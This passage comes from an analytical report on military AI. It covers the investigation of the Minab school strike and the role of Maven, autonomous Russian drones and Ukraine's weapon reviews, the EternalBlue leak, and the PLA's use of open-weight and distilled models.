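Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human analysts, who they said overlooked subtle changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and that a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 gives his view some support, since it involved no AI and reportedly happened because planners had relied on an outdated map.

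Palantir also denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir has an interest in saying this, but nothing public contradicts it.

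The officials who described the investigation said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They did not claim that Maven had invented the target. Nobody has explained why the personnel expected Maven to flag such intelligence. Their mistake differed from ordinary automation bias because they apparently relied on a check that the system may never have made. Just Security raises a related worry, that an old label could gain "a false aura of analytical confidence" by passing through such a system.

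CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. The New Arab does not name the platform that displayed the alerts about old intelligence. If it was Maven, its users did see alerts and ignored them because they were in a hurry. If it was another program, they may have ignored the alerts partly because they trusted Maven to catch anything serious.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. So the check was technically possible, at least within a few months. The Pentagon had made Maven central to its operations without making sure that either the software or a person would do this check.

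Albergotti was probably right about where the error began, because the wrong label was older than the military's reliance on Maven. But he was writing on 18 March, soon after the investigation started, and the origin of the error does not explain why it had not been corrected before the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field that had declined while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He recalled that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

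The rush helps explain why nobody corrected the database just before the strikes, particularly if officers ignored alerts to save time, but it cannot explain why nobody did so between 2019 and early 2026. It also made a bad database more dangerous. If one entry in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military and nobody catches the mistake, a list of 50 targets would contain such a building about one time in ten, while a list of 1,000 would contain two on average. A military that uses software to attack more targets in a day therefore needs cleaner data or better checking to avoid making more mistakes than before. Central Command still had the same database, and its civilian harm team was a tenth of its former size.

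Of these explanations, the uncorrected entry has the most evidence, from satellite images and several independent news reports. The evidence for haste and for the effect of the staff cuts comes mainly from unnamed officials, though the cuts themselves are less in doubt. Overreliance on AI is the hardest to assess, because it depends on what some officers privately expected from a program. The officials who report it may also prefer to spread the blame.

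### The UN mission and the question of war crimes

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the school strike and another American attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. The mission wrote, in a report quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence." The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

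Others had reached part of this conclusion earlier. Amnesty International found in March that American forces had violated humanitarian law by not taking all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) found only that the United States appeared not to have taken such precautions, and urged it to investigate the attack as a war crime.

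The case that the strike broke the rule on precautions is persuasive. The planners were not under fire, and the school was a fixed building that anyone could see in commercial satellite images. Just Security says such old intelligence is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and treats the failure to verify as a separate violation from the attack on a civilian building.

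Calling the strike a war crime is harder. Just Security argues that international criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough, and that nobody in the chain appears to have known the building was a school. It also considers commanders unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone specifically warned them about the mistake. The warnings CNN reported somewhat strengthen the mission's case, because they suggest officials knew their intelligence was unreliable and used it anyway. But officials warned that some entries are old may still not know that a particular building is full of children. The disagreement may be about whether knowingly taking such a risk is enough for a war crime.

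According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law would be more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that someone neglected a duty they knew or should have known they had, but not that they intended to hit a school. But the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update the database. It would also be difficult to hold one person responsible for a mistake that many people had several years to correct.

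### The American response

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* reports that he said in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." On 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

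Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation in March, and in May he connected the explosion at the school with an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives. He also promised transparency. The officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon says it is still under way. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

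Members of Congress have tried several ways to get the findings. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran, including at Minab.

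In mid-October *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff the report would not come out before the elections. The story cited anonymous sources and said the date was not final. On 27 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions and the United States had not acknowledged responsibility, according to ABC Color. By then a court in Tehran had held a first hearing in a civil case that victims' families had brought against Washington.

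The Pentagon may have good reasons to keep some details secret, since it was still carrying out occasional operations against Iran in November and a full report would reveal how it chooses targets. These reasons apply less to a short statement that admits the strike and names the failed checks. Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group that opposes the war, argues that the silence risks repeating the same errors. Palantir's changes to Maven suggest that some corrections are going ahead without a published report, and Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October. Neither the changes nor the symposium shows whether anyone has corrected the rest of the target database.

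On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, a vote that blocked them for the time being. The articles accused him of dismantling the system for limiting civilian casualties, cited Minab, and also covered the legality of the war and other military operations, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. Hegseth called the charges policy disagreements. Democrats may revive the effort when they take control of the House in January.

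Congress could also force the Pentagon to hand over the report. Both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill would require this, but the chambers had not agreed on a final text by 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to submit it to the Armed Services Committee. It would not necessarily make the report public, and the Pentagon could delay the start of the 30 days for as long as it could maintain that the investigation was unfinished.

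## Drones that choose their own targets in the war in Ukraine

American analysts had years to notice that the building in Minab was a school, but Russian and Ukrainian engineers change their drones' software in weeks or even days. Some of the newest drones appear to choose what to hit without a human operator, and in July 2026 one of these drones killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires them to review new weapons even during the war.

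### Why jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers using video the drone sends back over a radio link, and the drone may also rely on satellite navigation. A jammer drowns out these signals. The radio link is usually weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and buildings or hills block the signal, so a defender may need to jam it for only a few seconds.

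*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) attributes Russia's move beyond remote control to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, expects Ukraine to face the same pressure. He predicted in an interview that jamming would eventually cover all of Russia, so Ukraine's long-range drones would need another way to find their targets (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026).

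A drone without a radio link also gives less warning. Most Ukrainian drone detectors work by detecting control signals, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, so they miss a drone that transmits nothing. AI guidance also often reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, according to an earlier study by Bondar reported in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

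Drones can operate despite jamming without being fully autonomous. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Much of the benefit of AI comes from helping a drone reach a target that a person has already picked.

### From lock-on to target selection

In the simplest use of AI, the pilot chooses a target on the screen and software steers the drone only through the final approach, following the target even if the signal drops. Until recently this was the only use of machine vision at scale in the war, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published by the Russian news site Meduza. A person still identifies the target, but once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside it.

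Other software replaces satellite navigation by comparing the drone's camera view with stored pictures of the ground, but a person still chooses the destination. Outlook India (2026) points out that resistance to jamming does not itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, because an operator may still select and approve the target. Ukraine's newest interceptors carry out most of an interception by themselves, but the defence ministry said in June that an operator selects the incoming attack drone and gives the order to engage it.

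People's role changes most when the drone receives only an area and a type of object to look for. Beskrestnov's example is an instruction to fly in a certain direction and look for the first warehouse. People still decide where to send the drone, what it should recognize and which pictures to train it on, but they make all these choices before launch, and nobody asks who is inside the particular warehouse it finds.

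Drones that choose their own targets seem to be recent and still uncommon in the war in Ukraine. In 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian AI helped with recognition, tracking and navigation but typically did not find, select and attack a target on its own. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reached a similar conclusion about both sides. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* also describes full autonomy as rare.

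The main exception is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Bondar considers it "likely" that Russia has used the V2U in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian specialists found no equipment that would let an operator control it, but did find a computer able to run recognition software. The drones flew in groups and apparently used markings on each other's bodies to coordinate. In May 2026, according to Gwara Media, Russian troops used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv.

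### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia then put the technology on the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone. On 6 July a group of about six flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Early reports counted two dead and nine injured.

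The New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. According to Meduza's summary of the evidence, the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and that students and robotics companies use. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its product but said it does not sell them in Russia.

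The modules were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that listed the kinds of object it had been trained to recognize and attack. They concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it would choose its exact target itself, probably a propane tank.

The evidence is strong that nobody was piloting the drone, but weaker that it chose its own target. The missing antenna is equally consistent with a drone that flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The claim that the drone chose its target therefore rests on its code, which Ukrainian experts have described but apparently not published for others to check. Russia has not publicly confirmed their findings.

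It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered unencrypted modules both from this attack and from intact test drones, whereas The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones. Ukrainian officials showed the American reporters two unexploded drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Investigators may well have examined that wreckage, but outsiders mostly have to infer the drone's abilities from similar aircraft.

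Those aircraft may have differed. A few days before the strike, Beskrestnov described another Molniya with a camera and a computer but no antenna, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Mediafax identifies that drone's computer as a FlyCore FC-202 board, not an Nvidia module. Russia may have been trying several designs at once, or someone may have misidentified a part.

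Kateryna Bondar told the New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's account, her statement depends on the findings holding up. Bondar's April report says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties", so there may have been earlier victims, perhaps injured people or deaths that nobody could firmly link to an autonomous drone.

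The three people died because the drone hit a building before it reached its target, not because its software mistook them for a propane tank. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could also have hit the building. Weapons reviewers might have caught this danger by asking how reliably the drone clears tall buildings, and might then have forbidden its use over a city.

Humans also largely chose the target. A petrol station that serves civilians is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target if an army gets its fuel there. Whoever programmed the route had to decide before launch whether this station was a lawful target. Software that recognizes propane tanks cannot be used to determine this, because the tanks look the same whether civilians or soldiers buy the gas.

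Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Beskrestnov says Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network. Nothing public indicates that Russian lawyers reviewed the system before these tests. Bondar describes a pattern in which volunteers and civilian engineers build a weapon, troops try it in combat, and the state pays for mass production if it works. In that pattern, a legal review at the purchasing stage would come after the first use. An AI bill that the Russian government put forward in March exempts defence and security uses altogether.

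### How Ukraine approves drones and software

Ukraine has tried to speed up approval. In April 2023 it launched Brave1, a state platform that brings together ministries and developers of military technology, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*. The defence ministry approved 60 new ground robot models in 2025 and another 50 by June 2026, according to 24ur's *Fedorov* (2026). The rate rose from just over one a week to about two.

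These figures do not show how long each approval took or what requirements a model had to meet. Many of the robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, so they need little legal scrutiny, and officials can examine several models at once. But Ukraine has more than 700 drone manufacturers, and a single office would need many lawyers and engineers to give every new armed model a thorough legal review. Public accounts do not make clear who does these reviews or how much time the reviewers get.

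The rules on autonomy are also unclear. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. It also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. By March 2025, an expert had told GZERO Media that the country had no regulation limiting military AI at all, and called this "almost an official position." The ministry may have written its rules later, or they may be operating instructions that the expert did not count as regulation.

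Danylo Tsvok, head of the ministry's Defense AI Center, has said that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons and that a person still makes the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press. But Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him on 17 July, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Both statements can be true only if Tsvok meant weapons for regular service or the tests had an exemption. Such an exemption would work much like a waiver under the Pentagon's directive, except that Ukraine does not appear to have published any conditions for it.

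An earlier Ukrainian test may have gone further. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no connection to an operator. He said they hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence of these deaths, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. If it is accurate, somebody approved a first use of an autonomous weapon two years before the public heard of it, and no account names that person.

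Developers keep changing systems after they enter service. They updated Delta, Ukraine's battlefield-information software, while units were fighting with it, and *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that updates arrived in days rather than months. *Ukraine allows partners to train AI* (RBC-Ukraine) reports that the ministry also runs a platform where companies can train models on constantly updated battlefield data, including millions of labelled frames from combat flights. A drone's recognition software can therefore change many times without any change to the drone's body or name.

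### When an update makes a weapon new

Two American officers, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, describe a scenario in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the software stops recognizing the tanks. Engineers might have to fix this within hours. Something similar is already happening in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainians have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse Russian drones.

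In the US Army, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer counts. The Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, similarly calls for a new review after "significant changes" to a cyber weapon, but not after minor changes that do not affect its operational effects.

Neither test settles every case, but four kinds of change could serve as triggers:

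- a new function, such as following a target after the radio link fails
- a new class of target, such as trucks as well as tanks
- a new environment, such as a city instead of open fields
- retraining on new data

A new function or target class is fairly easy to spot because an engineer must add it deliberately. A new environment is easier to miss, since a unit can move the same drone to a different town without changing the software. Retraining causes the most difficulty. The list of functions and targets stays the same, but new examples can make the software better at recognizing disguised tanks and more likely to target tractors. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a review, but do not propose an answer.

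Lawyers have already faced this problem with cyber weapons. Vestner and Borgesano explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that these tools often need frequent changes because developers tailor them to a particular operation. Reviews may have to continue during the fighting, and the commander's legal adviser can sometimes conduct them. Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and links the review to the duty to take precautions. Vestner and Borgesano think this approach could also work for AI.

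The German approach suits a drone mission with a known target and place. It suits a mass software update less well, because a cyber team may use a tool once against a single network, whereas a drone maker may send new software to hundreds of crews who will use it in places no lawyer has considered. Experience with cyber tools is more helpful for testing, since militaries already try them on copies of real networks. A state could similarly run every new version of a drone's software on a fixed set of test videos, though simulations never reproduce the battlefield exactly.

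### An update that recognizes vehicles

Suppose lawyers have approved a small attack drone for use under remote control, and the manufacturer then offers an update that lets it recognize vehicles. Whether the update makes the drone a new weapon depends on what the drone does after it recognizes a vehicle.

The update might only draw boxes around vehicles on the pilot's screen. The pilot still identifies and chooses each target, so this is probably a minor change under the Tallinn test. Automation bias could still affect who gets hurt, so a unit's lawyer should at least ask how often the boxes are wrong and whether pilots have seen examples of the mistakes.

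If the update also lets the drone follow a chosen vehicle after losing its signal, it adds a function and should get a new review. The reviewer can keep most of the old approval and concentrate on the last seconds of flight, checking how often the software switches to another vehicle when two pass close together and what the drone does if it loses its target. If it then looks for another vehicle, it has started choosing targets, even if the manufacturer calls the feature a tracking aid.

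An update that sends the drone to search an area and attack any military vehicle it finds makes the drone an autonomous weapon, which needs a full review and, in the United States, would normally need senior review too. Suppose tests show that the software correctly marks 90 per cent of military vehicles as targets, but also marks 5 per cent of civilian ones. In an area near the front with 20 military and 80 civilian vehicles, it would mark 18 military vehicles and four civilian ones. On the edge of a town with ten military and 500 civilian vehicles, it would mark nine military and 25 civilian.

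If the drone is equally likely to attack any vehicle it has marked, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle rises from about 18 per cent to 74 per cent, even though the software is unchanged. An approval for this drone would therefore have to specify where crews may use it. If engineers later retrained the software to recognize disguised tanks and its error rate for civilian vehicles rose to 8 per cent, the drone would mark 40 of them near the town. A rule that covered only new functions or target classes would miss this change, but repeating the original tests would probably reveal it.

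### Lawyers near the front

McKee and Colclough doubt that one Army office in Washington can keep up with this kind of change. Even the Pentagon's ten-day limit for reviewing counter-drone weapons would be too long for an update that troops need within hours. They propose letting legal advisers in combat units do preliminary reviews, with final approval coming from higher up as the weapon matures. They would also let the headquarters for a theatre of war review modifications to a system whose basic version has already passed review. Finally, they propose a faster central board that could use AI to sort requests and put the urgent ones first.

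The second proposal seems the most practical. The central office could approve the drone for certain target classes, places and error rates, and the theatre's lawyers would check each update and send it back to the central office if it went beyond those limits. Buchan's doubt that reviewers in the field would have the technical knowledge applies more to the first proposal. A legal adviser in a brigade under attack would also find it hard to refuse an update that the commander wants.

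Another Lieber Institute article, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), argues that the war has left the requirement for human approval of each strike "effectively dead." It proposes placing responsibility instead on the people who select a drone's program and mark on a map where it may operate. Declaring the requirement dead seems premature, given how rare full autonomy still is. But the proposal would be useful for drones that do choose their own targets, because it would record a commander's decision at the last point when a person can still make one. It would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia, however, if the person marking the map considered a petrol station an acceptable target.

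### Whether delay costs defenders' lives

Ukraine has a stronger case for speed than a state preparing a war of its own choosing, because it is fighting a larger army that keeps attacking its cities while lawyers review new weapons. Fedorov argues that robots and drones should fight wherever possible because this is "the way to save the lives of our soldiers," according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. Tsvok says AI already reduces military casualties and that democracies that do not invest in it may become unable to defend themselves, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026). If jamming has made a brigade's drones useless, soldiers in the trenches may die each day that a working update is under review.

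Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. He also thinks a human in the loop is largely an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, a rule requiring a human in the loop may slow a defender without protecting many civilians.

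This argument works best for updates that restore what a drone could already do, such as following a chosen tank through jamming. Such updates can be reviewed quickly. The argument is less persuasive for drones that choose their own targets, because Ukraine gets much of the benefit of AI without them. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's AI-assisted interceptors succeed up to 95 per cent of the time and account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. The ministry says operators choose the targets of the newest interceptors.

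Mistakes would also often harm Ukraine's own people. Most of the fighting is on Ukrainian land, where a drone that attacks any vehicle may hit a family trying to leave or a Ukrainian crew that took a wrong turn. Kokhanovskyy said of the drones in the 2024 test, "Everything it sees will be killed." Whatever the law required, a commander would want to know how such a drone performs before launching it near his own troops.

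Kreps argues that speed becomes a weakness when armies adopt AI faster than they can train with, test and supervise it. She wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry a record of its time, software version and supporting evidence, so that commanders can find out what went wrong. Such records would let Ukraine approve an update quickly and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. But they are harder to get from a drone that has no radio link and destroys itself on impact. Kokhanovskyy says that after the 2024 test, operators had to fly other drones to the area to find out what the first ten had hit.

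## How copied software spreads: the EternalBlue leak and military AI

A factory that makes 1,000 more attack drones has to buy 1,000 more motors and airframes, but it can copy their guidance software for almost nothing. Anyone else who gets hold of the software can copy it just as cheaply. A state that fields it early to get ahead of a rival may end up supplying that rival. The best-documented case is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that contained no AI.

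### The leak of April 2017

EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows. It is generally attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which knew for more than five years about the Windows flaw the tool relied on and did not tell Microsoft. The agency warned the company only after learning that someone might have stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had failed to find a buyer at auction, published EternalBlue online.

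Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 300,000 computers, locking their files and demanding a ransom. Its victims included Britain's National Health Service and Russia's interior ministry. Some estimates put the losses at up to $4 billion and others at more than $8 billion. The main suspect is the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to North Korea.

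On 27 June another program, NotPetya, struck Ukrainian ministries, banks and electricity firms. It spread to several other countries, including Germany, the United States, Australia and Russia. Ukrainian authorities and the CIA blamed Russia for the attack. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue only helped the two programs to spread, so the leak does not account for all of these losses.

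The NSA may have lost control of EternalBlue more than a year before the leak. A Chinese hacking group known as Buckeye reportedly used the tool from March 2016. The group may have acquired it by studying an American attack, which would mean that the NSA exposed the tool by using it.

### What the first user lost

After EternalBlue leaked, the NSA was no longer the only group that could use it, and the agency could not recall the copies or control their targets. The people behind WannaCry did not need whatever approval the NSA had required of its own operators, and their attack hit hospitals. EternalBlue also became less useful to the NSA, because Microsoft's fix closed the flaw on every computer that installed it.

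Microsoft compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. But a thief can fire a stolen Tomahawk only once, whereas thousands of people could use EternalBlue at the same time. EternalBlue was also easier to defend against, because a free update protected a computer from it and nothing comparable protects a building from a missile. Microsoft's critics replied that the company had sold the flawed product and had at first limited the free fix to newer versions of Windows. Rob Graham, a security consultant, blamed organisations that left their computers without updates for two years. They all have a point, but only the NSA could have prevented the leak's consequences, by telling Microsoft about the flaw years earlier.

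A weapons review does not cover misuse, so it would probably have missed this problem. The policy approval is a better place to consider it. Before the first use, an official could ask how the state would cope if an enemy had the same tool a year later, and whether a fix would be ready.

A fix may not exist for military AI. A model that recognizes vehicles does not depend on a secret flaw in the enemy's computers, so no company can disable every copy with an update. An enemy can disguise its vehicles, but somebody may retrain the model to recognize the disguise.

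### Published weights

The easiest way for an armed force to obtain a capable model is to download one with open weights. The force can then run the model on its own computers and train it further on military material without the developer knowing.

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military tool built on Llama, a model published by the American company Meta. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report. ChatBIT used a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (RSIS, *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI*, 2025). Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) reports that ChatBIT appeared to do well in demonstrations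 of intelligence and mission-support work and outperformed comparable models. Demonstrations are weak evidence of military value, and these accounts do not show that troops used ChatBIT in an operation. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once the model was on a PLA computer.

American politicians reacted by calling for limits on publishing weights. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argued against such limits. Later events give its argument some support, because PLA buyers soon had capable Chinese models to choose from, and withholding American weights would no longer have denied them one. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and one that mentioned its rival Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use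 in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that asked for DeepSeek-based tools. The counts may differ because the researchers searched different records.

IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The report traces the PLA's interest to at least October 2024, when the PLA issued a notice seeking GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu for a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. In another notice, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where personnel practise attacks, and requested "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access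 to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes the same two phrases from a notice of March 2025, so the two notices may concern the same project.

All of these documents show what the PLA wanted to buy. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

### Stolen weights and imitation

A hacker or an employee can still steal weights that a developer keeps private. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of ChatBIT takes up about 26 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, and a model with a trillion parameters would fit on a portable drive. In early 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama, which the company had offered only to approved researchers, appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta announced the model. There is no public evidence that an armed force has run stolen weights, but a spy agency that stole some would probably keep it secret.

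Engineers can also imitate a model without having its weights, using a method called distillation. They send the model many questions, record the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. A company can block accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but the people behind them keep the answers they have already collected.

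An imitation may fall short of the original on tasks that the recorded answers do not cover. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model failed the hardest levels of a test in writing software that exploits security flaws, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. Less computing power or less specialised training could also explain the gap. Kimi K3 was still useful to an attacker, since it helped with offensive tasks without refusing. CAISI, the American institute, found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, which had recently been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks.

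### Captured drones and licensed sales

A drone carries its software into enemy territory. Ukrainian investigators could read the code on Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted. An engineer who recovers a working model can install it in another drone or test it in a laboratory to find out what fools it. If both sides already have similar software, testing the model is probably more useful than reusing it, because the tests show the defender which disguises and decoys will work. Encryption would make the model harder to recover, but it would add cost and work to a drone whose main advantage is its low price.

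Allies usually obtain software by buying it. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software used in the American strikes on Iran, about six months after setting out what it needed. A sale gives the supplier more control than a leak does, since a contract can restrict use and the supplier can send corrections to every customer. The American legal review does not carry over to the buyer, so members bound by Article 36 may still have to do their own. Six months is enough for a careful review if the lawyers start when the buyers do instead of waiting for delivery.

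### Sharing within the Pentagon

Most copying of military software is deliberate and happens within one armed force. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, makes reuse the default. Units must look for existing software before building their own and treat code as belonging to the whole department, "not program-specific property." They should normally share source code and algorithms with the rest of the department.

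The instruction also allows test records to be passed on with the software. The office that builds a program produces a standard package of evidence, which includes a list of the program's components, a record of how they were assembled and security scan results. Officials elsewhere are to accept this package instead of repeating the assessment. The package must identify known weaknesses and remaining risks, so a unit that reuses the program should at least learn what the original testers found.

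This could save a lot of time without removing a check. If ten units each spent three weeks scanning the same program, nine of the scans would probably add little. But the shared evidence mostly covers security, and a program that is secure against hackers can still pick the wrong targets, particularly in a place its testers did not consider. The instruction partly addresses this by requiring units to assess the risks of each AI capability for its particular use and to check its performance before deployment. A commander in a hurry may still be tempted to treat the accepted package as proof that the whole system works.

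The federal sharing law behind the instruction exempts code whose existence is classified, code written mainly for national security systems and code used by intelligence agencies. Much targeting software would probably be exempt. Other code with a military use must be protected from outsiders, but units share it inside the department.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How long a state keeps a lead in AI depends partly on how soon anyone can download a similar model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

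Epoch combines many tests into one score and, for each day, looks for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open one. This standard is generous because an open model can count as having caught up even with a somewhat lower score. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some open models may have done badly on private tests because outside companies ran them poorly.

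Other estimates are mostly longer:

- Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the American government's overall figure for one leading Chinese model, tested in April.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, puts the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.
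- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for cyber tasks, from 16 October, of six to seven months.

The lag is roughly four to eight months, depending on the task and the test. None of these tests measures how well a model works in a targeting system. The lag matters less for small attack drones because they run compact recognition software on cheap computers and do not need the newest language model.

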